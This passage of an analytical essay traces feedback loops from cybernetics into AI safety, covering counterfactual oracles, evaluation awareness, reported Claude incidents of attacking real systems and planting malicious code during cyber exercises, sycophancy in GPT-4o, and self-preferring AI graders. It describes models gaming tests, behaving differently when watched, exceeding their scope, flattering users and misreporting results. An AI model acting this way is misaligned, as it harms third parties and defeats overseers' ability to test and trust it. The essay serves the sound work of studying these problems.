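Perdomo traces the problem back through Simon to the economist Friedrich Hayek, and also cites Morgenstern and Merton. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) still cites Morgenstern's book and Grunberg and Modigliani's paper. Merton and Morgenstern both had personal links to early cybernetics, but the ideas came through economics and sociology.

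### Oracles whose answers nobody reads

AI safety researchers reached the same problem by thinking about oracles, meaning AI systems that only answer questions. People act on an oracle's answers, so it can cause harm even though it seems safer than a robot. If it gets a reward for being right, it may give an answer that makes itself true, or one that persuades its users to release it.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed, as a worst case, that at least one possible answer would free the oracle and that the oracle could find it. They proposed a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody would read its answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later rewards the oracle for how accurately it predicted what happened. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads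 its answer. It therefore gains nothing by influencing its readers, and its best answer is the expected outcome in a world where the answer stays hidden.

They tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies made between 0 and 25. If people did see it, a company made 70% of that baseline plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from erasures, the cases where nobody saw the prediction, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the others. For a company with a baseline of 6, the network predicts 6, but publishing that prediction raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would come true, and ordinary retraining would move toward it because the slope of 0.6 is below 1.

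Whether 6 is a useful answer depends on why someone asked. An investor wants to know what the company will actually make, but someone asking about future dangers wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, so that people can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and suggests a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model the system uses for planning.

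The design also requires that the oracle be unable to influence the automatic judge, which can score only questions with measurable answers. It fails if users respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. People do read these answers, so they can still be self-fulfilling, as when naming a share makes investors buy it. Splitting a longer answer between two such oracles is also risky. Two five-bit messages can together select one of 1,024 answers, and the combined answer might be harmful even if no five-bit message is dangerous alone.

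The reward causes a more basic problem. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives a forecaster the best expected score for an honest forecast only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If it does, a dishonest forecast can score better, as with the forecaster who predicts 16 but expects 18. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that the oracle scores points both for accuracy and for making the outcome more predictable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) looks at ways around this, including repeated retraining and a prediction market in which no single trader has much influence.

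Researchers began some of this work without knowing about performative prediction. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post about oracles, Treutlein and Hudson thank a colleague for "bringing the performative prediction literature to our attention". If AI safety researchers could miss a closely related branch of machine learning, it's not surprising that they missed second-order cybernetics, a much less closely related field.

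### Learners that shift their own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a learning system would exploit its influence on its data. A news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by driving away the readers it finds hard to predict. Krueger et al. called the incentive to drive readers away hidden if the learner does not act on it, and built simple tests to find out what would reveal it.

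In the first test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero. The right prediction was zero for both. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would have no spread at the next step, making it easy to predict. In the other test, a learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
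|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gives half a point more immediately, but always cooperating yields 0 points per round, compared with −½ for always defecting. The learner was trained to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should have defected. Cooperation is usually desirable, but here it counted as failure because it meant giving up immediate reward to improve the situation later.

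Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests. Later experiments added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, learners often failed, even though the measure of success hadn't changed. No learner was looking ahead, but those that happened to make their own future easier scored better, so the selection process copied them.

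Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed even without selection, and ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. When a learner seldom changes its move, cooperation is mostly followed by a reward of 0 and defection by −½, so its estimates can reflect this correlation rather than the effect of the move. This happened only when the researchers gave the learner a particular starting state and an artificial first memory. Without them, it always learned to defect.

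Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw were more likely to return. Over 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. It caused more change than ordinary training only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and less change below that level. A test on weak recommenders would therefore have missed the problem.

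The researchers tried to fix this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each one left the benefits of its influence to another. In the prisoner's dilemma, this brought cooperation down to near the ordinary level, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. The moves prevented every failure in the Q-learning runs. They didn't noticeably reduce the changes in readers in the news simulation, perhaps because the copies soon had different readers. The researchers called that simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality" and had built the readers' reactions into it, so it is much weaker evidence about real news services than about what training methods can bring out.

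Similar loops now occur when language models help select the prompts and answers for their own further training. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats this as a case of performative prediction and studies how uncertainty carries over from one round to the next. In the worked example, the slope is 0.5, so an error of 1 in one round's estimate shifts the next average by 0.5 and the one after by 0.25. With a slope of 1.2, the error would grow each round. Confidence intervals that ignore the loop can therefore be wrong even if every round has plenty of data.

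### Asking for predictions from a better world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers how people could safely get useful work out of a language model that only predicts text. They might give it the opening of an excellent paper on AI safety and let it predict the rest. Like the counterfactual oracle, the model would then describe a world that may differ from the real one, in this case one where somebody wrote that paper.

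The danger is that the model may infer that the most likely author is a hostile superintelligence, and write what such an author would write. Suppose the model assigns a 1% probability to one existing. If one exists, the chance of a paper this good is 50%, and if not, it is 1%. Once the model has seen the opening, the probability of a hostile author is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.0099), or about a third. Asking for an ordinary paper, equally likely in both worlds, would have left that probability at 1%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that asking for more means conditioning on something less likely, which adds risk. But it also holds that if a hostile superintelligence probably doesn't exist yet, conditioning on a good outcome and acting on the result can work much better than just hoping for a good outcome.

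### Choosing what to measure

All these models treat circular causality more precisely than second-order cybernetics did. They can be used to work out when a loop settles, when it runs away and when a stable result is a bad one. But their basic form assumes that using the same predictive model at two different times produces the same data, which makes the population a trivial machine in von Foerster's terms. People remember how a bank or a news service treated them, and some later versions of the theory allow for that. The readers in Krueger's simulation were non-trivial because their interests depended on what they had already seen.

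The theory also assumes that somebody has already chosen which outcome to predict and which errors count. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects that researchers treat performativity as a technical problem to be solved by finding an equilibrium, when institutions should keep dealing with its effects for as long as they use a model. This describes much of the field fairly, but an institution still needs to know whether its feedback loop will grow out of control, and the mathematics of equilibrium can help it find out.

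A second-order cyberneticist would also study the person who chose the measure. If the school with the threshold judges its predictions by accuracy, it will prefer those near 50%, even though 20 more pupils in every 100 then drop out. Perdomo sees this problem and suggests that a loss function could reward good outcomes as well as accurate predictions. But somebody has to decide which outcomes are good, and whether to count pupils who stay but learn nothing. Ashby had assumed that someone outside the analysis made this decision. Von Foerster insisted that whoever makes it is responsible for it, though he offered no method for making it well.

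## 2023–2026: evaluating models that recognise evaluations

Developers and governments judge whether a language model is safe partly by putting it in situations where it could lie, cheat or help with a crime, and recording what it does. These tests are useful only if the model would behave in much the same way elsewhere. But the model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently, so a test can change the behaviour it measures, as a published forecast can change an election.

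In 2024 Anthropic tested whether its model Claude 3 Opus could find a sentence planted in a long text. Claude found it and added that somebody might have put it there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Researchers now use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell, or tendency to suspect, that it is being tested.

### Ability, suspicion and behaviour

A model may be able to recognise a test when asked, yet never mention it otherwise. Or it may write that it suspects a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models produce before they answer, and it may act differently because of that suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. A perfectly invariant model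 could recognise every test without making the results less reliable.

If behaviour does change, it can change in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks the consequences are imaginary. In a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose or find a way to cheat. Testers who know only that a model suspected a test therefore can't tell whether its score is too high or too low.

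*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, reading the internal activity of six openly available models, could separate test prompts from real ones much better than chance. This doesn't prove that the models use the difference, because the classifier might detect a contrast in topic or style that doesn't affect their behaviour. Several experiments cited by Li and colleagues provide better evidence. When researchers strengthened or suppressed the activity associated with test awareness, the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

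### Asking models to spot tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of models' ability to recognise evaluations. The researchers collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which were tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, below a simple human baseline of 0.92. On transcripts of models using tools to carry out tasks, the best score was 0.95.

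The human score suggests that recognising these tests took no special insight. Many of them looked like tests, and a model trained on a lot of ordinary conversation could detect this too.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. The top score isn't directly comparable with the 0.83 from 2025 because the transcripts and questions had changed, and the researchers found that such changes affect scores a good deal.

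One of these changes is the wording of the question. The researchers wrote or collected 20 questions asking whether a transcript came from a test, and chose up to five that worked best for each model. Using the 2025 set of questions for every model could lower a score by as much as 0.08. On two sets of test transcripts, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but nearly always did when asked about its origin. Both answers can be reasonable, since a tester may copy a practical task from somebody's job.

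The source of the real conversations also affects the results. Six models each rated conversations that all six had generated in real use, on a scale from 0 (real) to 1 (test). None of the conversations were tests, but the average rating varied with the model that had written the answers. It was 0.41 for Claude Opus, 0.53 for GPT and 0.60 for Gemini. The same models would therefore seem better at spotting tests if a tester took all the real examples from Claude rather than Gemini.

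Asking the question may also make the model suspect a test. If this raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, because it depends only on how the transcripts rank, but it falls if the scores of doubtful real conversations rise more than those of obvious tests. Li and colleagues admit that they can't measure this effect without a way of asking that doesn't suggest the answer. They treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but that assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

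### Suspicions that models write down

A model's chain of thought can show that it suspects it is being tested, even when nobody has asked. According to Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to catch it scheming, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found a higher rate in a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

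Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 was 43%, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. This doesn't contradict UK AISI's figure, because UK AISI counted cases in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and counted only transcripts where awareness of a test seemed to shape a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic did not say whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. The objection is fair, because measuring the effect of a suspicion requires comparing runs with it to similar runs without it.

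When suspicion is this common, a clean test result reveals much less about how a model acts when it suspects nothing. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no misbehaviour. Normally they could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 40 runs show how it acts when it suspects nothing, and the upper bound rises to about 7%. Even that is optimistic, because a model can suspect a test without writing so, and a scenario that arouses no suspicion may be unusual in other ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its safety case the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

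### Real systems mistaken for simulations

Models also mistake real systems for part of a test. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity exercises, and it later found a fourth incident. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

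In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant malicious code in PyPI, the main public library of Python software. It spent more than a thousand steps trying to get an email address and a phone number to register an account. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, and one of them, belonging to a security company, leaked a password that Claude used to enter the company's live database. Throughout, its chain of thought mostly described the internet as a simulation, and it treated the security scanners that installed the code as actors in the exercise.

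Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have relied only on Claude's stated beliefs. By then the investigators had replayed parts of the transcripts many times, changing one thing and watching what the model did next. The table gives some of their results for Mythos 5.

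| What the investigators did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately | They judged 79% of the pieces real, against 1% in the original reasoning |
| Told the model that its answer was a private note | It admitted possible harm 27% of the time instead of 13% |
| Added signs that the target was real, just before it settled on its plan | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often |
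| Stated outright that the computer was on the public internet | It never continued by the same route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
| Reminded it which systems were in scope | It stopped at once in 90% of replays, but in only 40% if three turns had passed since the reminder |

The 79% and 1% figures are not quite comparable, because the fresh copies were answering a direct question, while the original model was writing freely and often didn't mention the subject. The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model directly whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it said that it might be in about 88% of replays. That figure fell to about 15% by step 250 and later to almost zero, then rose to about 40% after the software summarised the earlier conversation for the second time. The model's judgement therefore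 depended on its history as well as the evidence in front of it, as one would expect of von Foerster's non-trivial machines.

These results don't settle what Mythos 5 believed. Readings of its internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state. But the experiments showed that making the target look more real was not enough to stop the model, which the July explanation would not have predicted.

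Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. In follow-up questions, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission to attack 75% of the time. In the unaltered replays, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. A registration record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and an instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model's belief about whether it had permission mattered much more here than its belief about whether it was in a simulation.

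Opus 4.7's answers about permission also depended on how the investigators asked. When they then asked who had given the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, Opus 4.7 admitted every time that it had no permission. Pask was right that people can learn more from a system by talking to it, but the first answer would have misled an interviewer who asked nothing further.

### A test that involved real people

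In its own cybersecurity tests, UK AISI deliberately gave the model internet access so that it would have the tools a real attacker would have, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real harm resulted.

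Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model has written that nothing is real. The incidents support this advice, since a model's belief that it is in a simulation is a reasonable excuse only if the model can tell when it isn't in one.

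Anthropic had tried a similar recreation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake. Since it was fake, Anthropic is cautious about what these rates mean for the real world. It also warns that the rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

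According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or greater awareness of tests. More simulated tests of the same kind can't settle this, since both explanations predict good results. "Awareness" can also mean either of two suspicions, which may have opposite effects. A model that thinks its victims are imaginary has less reason to hold back, while one that thinks somebody is checking its conduct has more. Testers therefore need to record which suspicion a model expressed.

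### How the scoring rule changes the score

A model's score depends on the tester even if the model does not recognise that it is being evaluated. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), at Google, built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that answered one variant correctly also answered the others correctly.

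Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one success in several attempts at a group was enough, and averaged 85.8% when every attempt had to succeed. Among weaker models, the gap between the last two measures reached 80 percentage points.

The scores separate when a model's mistakes are independent of one another. A model that is right 97% of the time will then get four answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. If it instead always fails the same 3% of questions and never fails the rest, it will score 97% however often the tester repeats them. Requiring a correct answer on every try therefore shows whether errors are scattered or concentrated, which a single try cannot do.

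Which of these scores matters depends on how the model will be used. A mathematician whose computer can check every proof needs only one success in many attempts, while a company that lets a model pay its bills needs it to be right every time. No single score is therefore the model's real ability. The score depends on the observer because the tester has to choose a rule, but this is not relativism, since the model's answers determine the score under that rule.

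When writing their initial questions, Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries and that would seem absurd to fail. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means that 85.8% is not an estimate of how reliable the models are on easy questions in general.

### What a passed test can support

The numbers set by a language model's training normally stay fixed while people use it, but the text of the conversation changes, and the model processes that text again as it writes. The text serves as the internal state, as in Ashby's and Moore's machines. It isn't strictly hidden, since testers can read it, but testers who record only the latest question and answer leave out the rest, just as Ashby's experimenter left out the pendulum's speed.

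There are far too many of these states to test. If a model reads 1,000 pieces of text, each drawn from 100,000 possibilities, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations. Moore's bound on the length of a sufficient test is therefore useless here, and passing a test cannot prove that a model will never misbehave.

Moore's other limit, on what a test can reveal about a single machine, hardly applies, because testers can copy a model in any state. Anthropic's investigators could restart Mythos 5 at step 67 as often as they liked, changing one line each time. By doing so, they learned that a reminder has much less effect within three turns, which they could not have learned from the original run alone.

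Longer tests are useful because some states arise only late in a conversation. The runs in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 chose its plan after about 60 steps and published the malicious code after about 1,400, so a test of 50 steps would have missed both. Anthropic is now adapting its tests to include runs of thousands of turns and impossible tasks. But extra length also gives a model more chances to notice that something is artificial. Starting from a saved point avoids the wait, but the model may continue misbehaving because the earlier text already contains misbehaviour.

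The case for realistic tests is stronger, because a model can't respond to a difference that doesn't appear in what it reads. If tests and real conversations were indistinguishable, it would misbehave equally often in both. Partial resemblance also limits the gap. Suppose the best possible detector flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations. The rates of misbehaviour can then differ by at most 60 percentage points. A model would reach this limit if it misbehaved in every conversation the detector didn't flag, failing 20% of tests and 80% of real conversations. Testers would notice that many failures. The dangerous case is a detector that almost never misses a test, because the model can then misbehave in real conversations without getting caught.

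Testers can't apply this limit by plugging in a measured score, because the model they asked may be a worse detector than the best possible one, or may not have tried. They also can't make every test realistic, because the most convincing test of whether a model will attack strangers over the internet would give it internet access and put real people at risk. After its incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. These precautions protect outsiders, but they may also make a test easier to recognise.

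A passing result also applies only to the version tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before release. They could not have caught an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside testers to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It sells such services, but its point about timing is correct whoever does the testing.

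Testing is still useful here, although von Foerster concluded that it was hopeless for Ashby's box. Random testing still works for cases like those sampled, and testers can learn even more from a failure than from a pass. A failure proves that at least one route leads to bad behaviour, and testers can replay the run to find out which part of the route mattered.

### Whether psychologists already knew this

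A psychologist could reasonably object that evaluation awareness is an old problem with a new name. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A mathematics test written in difficult English, for example, may partly measure reading. In 1962 Martin Orne described what he called demand characteristics, the cues from which people in an experiment can infer what the experimenter expects. He had given volunteers a huge pile of pointless sums and told them to tear up each sheet after finishing it. They kept going for hours, apparently because they assumed the task had some purpose.

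Orne studied a mistake similar to the one Mythos 5 made. In 1965 he and Frederick Evans asked hypnotised people to pick up a dangerous snake and to throw acid at an assistant. Most of them tried to. So did people who were only pretending to be hypnotised, and many said afterwards that they had been sure the experimenters would not let anyone get hurt. The experimenters had in fact taken hidden precautions, so the experiment couldn't show what the same people would do to a stranger in the street. Anthropic's recreation with simulated victims has the same weakness.

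AI testers' methods also come from this tradition. Li and colleagues used analysis of variance, a standard statistical technique, to separate the effects of the judging model from those of the writing model. They adapted their correction from one that biologists use to remove differences between batches of genetic data. They also cite a study of test awareness whose title includes "the Hawthorne effect", named after a factory where researchers thought workers had produced more because someone was watching them. The private note in Anthropic's investigation resembles the promise of anonymity on a questionnaire.

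The simplest version of measurement theory fails when a model can recognise tests. It treats a score as a true value plus random error, so the errors cancel out as more questions are asked. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests, and misbehaves 10% of the time when it suspects nothing but never when it suspects a test. It will fail 0.4% of tests, and running a million more will only make that figure more precise. But psychologists already know about this kind of error, which they call systematic error, and they look for it by changing the conditions of the test rather than repeating it.

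The objection largely succeeds against second-order cybernetics. Someone following von Foerster's advice to include the observer would have asked how Anthropic's prompts and questions had shaped what Claude said. A psychologist would have asked the same thing and also known to vary the question and compare the answers.

This argument works less well against the older work of Ashby and Moore. Orne had to compare one group of people with another because he could not return a volunteer to an earlier moment and change a single sentence. Testers can do this with a model, and Moore's theory covers exactly this kind of experiment. It explains what testers gain from a second copy and what they cannot learn from any finite number of copies. Anyone who has restarted a program might discover the gain unaided, but the limit is easier to overlook when a model has just passed a thousand tests.

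Psychologists can usually find volunteers who have never heard of the experiment. AI testers are losing this advantage, because a new model may have learned from published descriptions of the tests given to earlier models.

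## 2024–2026: overseers whose actions change the models they oversee

Descriptions of old tests are only a small part of the training text about AI, which also includes novels about murderous computers, news of AI accidents and a great deal of AI safety research. The people who wrote these texts meant to describe AI or warn about it, but they also helped shape the next models. Raters, AI judges and monitoring tools also change the models they assess. Each is part of a causal loop, and the danger depends on how strongly each step in the loop affects the next.

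### What people write about AI

People write about AI systems that lie or seize power, and developers include this writing in pretraining data. A model learns from it how an AI assistant is likely to behave. When someone tells the model it is an AI assistant, it may behave that way, and people then write about what it did. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the middle of this loop. They trained four versions of a small language model on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text), varying only the text about AI. They gave each version 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

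For two of the versions, the researchers added texts in which AI systems faced such choices and behaved well or badly. These texts made up about 1% of the training data and matched the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching texts.

| Training text | Bad choices, questions with matching texts | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
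| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus texts about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus texts about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so 45% is weak evidence that the ordinary model expected AI to misbehave. The comparison with the filtered model is more informative. Writing about AI seems to have weakened the model's preference for the better action. The added texts about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which extended to the textbook questions. The texts about bad behaviour raised the rate only on the questions they matched.

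Judging by these numbers, the loop seems unlikely to run away by itself. The texts about bad behaviour came to 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly four billion words, and raised the rate of bad choices by at most six percentage points. If the effect is proportional, a six-point rise in misbehaviour would have to lead people to write another four billion words about it for the loop to sustain itself, and more for a larger training set. However, a developer can produce that much text on purpose. Tice's team had other models write nearly 15 million documents.

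All four versions then had the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, against 9% for the one previously trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model previously trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to text about bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier to train away. They had the resources for only one training run per version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

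The effect may not matter much in leading models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an attempt to reproduce it in a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about good behaviour, another on 230,000 about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well.

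The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice's own questions, though closer together. On tests of ordinary conversation, the two trained on the documents did about equally well, and at least as well as the third. The copy trained on documents about *bad* behaviour did best on one of these tests, which measured concern for people's long-term welfare. Average scores on tests of carrying out tasks did not differ significantly.

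This is a fairly serious failure to generalise, but the two experiments differed. OpenAI used about a sixteenth as much added text, and its further training included no safety training. Adding the text late probably doesn't explain the failure. When Tice's team added it only in the last 1% of pretraining, the model chose badly 15.2% of the time after further training, compared with 13.2% when the texts were spread throughout. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used and Tice's team did not, is a more likely cause, because it repeatedly rewards a model for something other than matching what it has read about AI.

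O'Brien, one of Tice's co-authors, considers self-fulfilling misalignment real but is unsure whether it is the most important risk. He also notes that training on text about good behaviour didn't protect models from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad advice starts to behave badly in general. Detailed accounts of incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face will enter future models' training data unless developers filter them out. Safety researchers still have reasons to publish. In Tice's experiment, adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of bad ones, and outsiders can't learn from an incident that nobody describes.

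### Models that influence their raters

When developers train a model on people's approval, the model's answers may change what people approve of. If they do, further training on approval rewards the model for answers that suit tastes it helped to create.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) formalizes this problem. The usual theory scores everything an AI does with one fixed reward function. The paper instead uses R_θ(s, a, s′), the score when the AI takes action a in situation s and situation s′ follows. Here θ stands for what the person currently wants. The same event can score differently under different values of θ, and the AI's actions can change θ.

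Suppose a novelist shows her drafts to an AI every week for ten weeks. At first she wants criticism, and values a week of it at 5 points and a week of praise at 2. If the AI gives her only praise for two weeks, she comes to want praise, and then values a week of it at 9 and a week of criticism at 1. A week without comments is always worth 3 to her.

| What the AI does for ten weeks | Total by her original wishes | Total by her changed wishes | Total by her wishes each week |
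|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Praises | 20 | 90 | 76 |
| Says nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |

An AI that maximises the total of her weekly approval will praise her, because two weeks of low approval lead to eight of very high approval. An AI that follows her original wishes will criticise her, but it would do so even if she had changed her mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such definitions of alignment and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One cautious definition allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of wishes. In this example it rules out both criticism and praise, so the AI says nothing.

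The table leaves out whether the novel is any good. If the novelist came to like praise because she now wrongly believes the book is finished, she could learn of her mistake from a publisher's rejection. Someone who learns to enjoy a new kind of music hasn't made that kind of mistake. A developer can check whether a change is one of taste or rests on a false belief, though this doesn't settle every case.

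A real case arose in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced users' anger or doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

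Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and went ahead because users in the trial liked the update. The trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If people give higher ratings to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them more and do better in the trial.

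OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Unlike the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, the company found out within days. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Restoring the old model, which in Ashby's terms was still an accessible state, could not undo the advice already given or return users to their earlier lives.

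The case is good evidence that approval can shape a model badly. It provides little evidence about whether the flattery changed what users wanted, because OpenAI published no measurements of that. There is some evidence from other systems that software can change people in this way. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts people saw altered the emotions they expressed in their own. The change was very small, and it was in mood rather than lasting wishes.

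Developers can weaken the loop by using a measure that doesn't depend on whether users enjoyed the answer. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to let experts' doubts block a release even when users' ratings were good. A developer could also ask users a month later whether the advice had worked. That would help more with advice about a boiler than with advice that had changed what the user wanted.

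### AI judges of AI work

AI models now grade much of the work AI models do, because people are too slow and expensive to read it all. The grades can determine which answers a developer trains on and which version it releases. If a grader favours work like its own, the next model will resemble the grader more closely and may then become the grader.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch could detect this preference only because its staff had judged the work independently.

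*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a related mistake from an earlier round of the same project. While running a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The mistake clearly illustrates von Foerster's point about observers who leave themselves out of their descriptions. But an ordinary research supervisor would also have caught it by asking why so many answers were blank.

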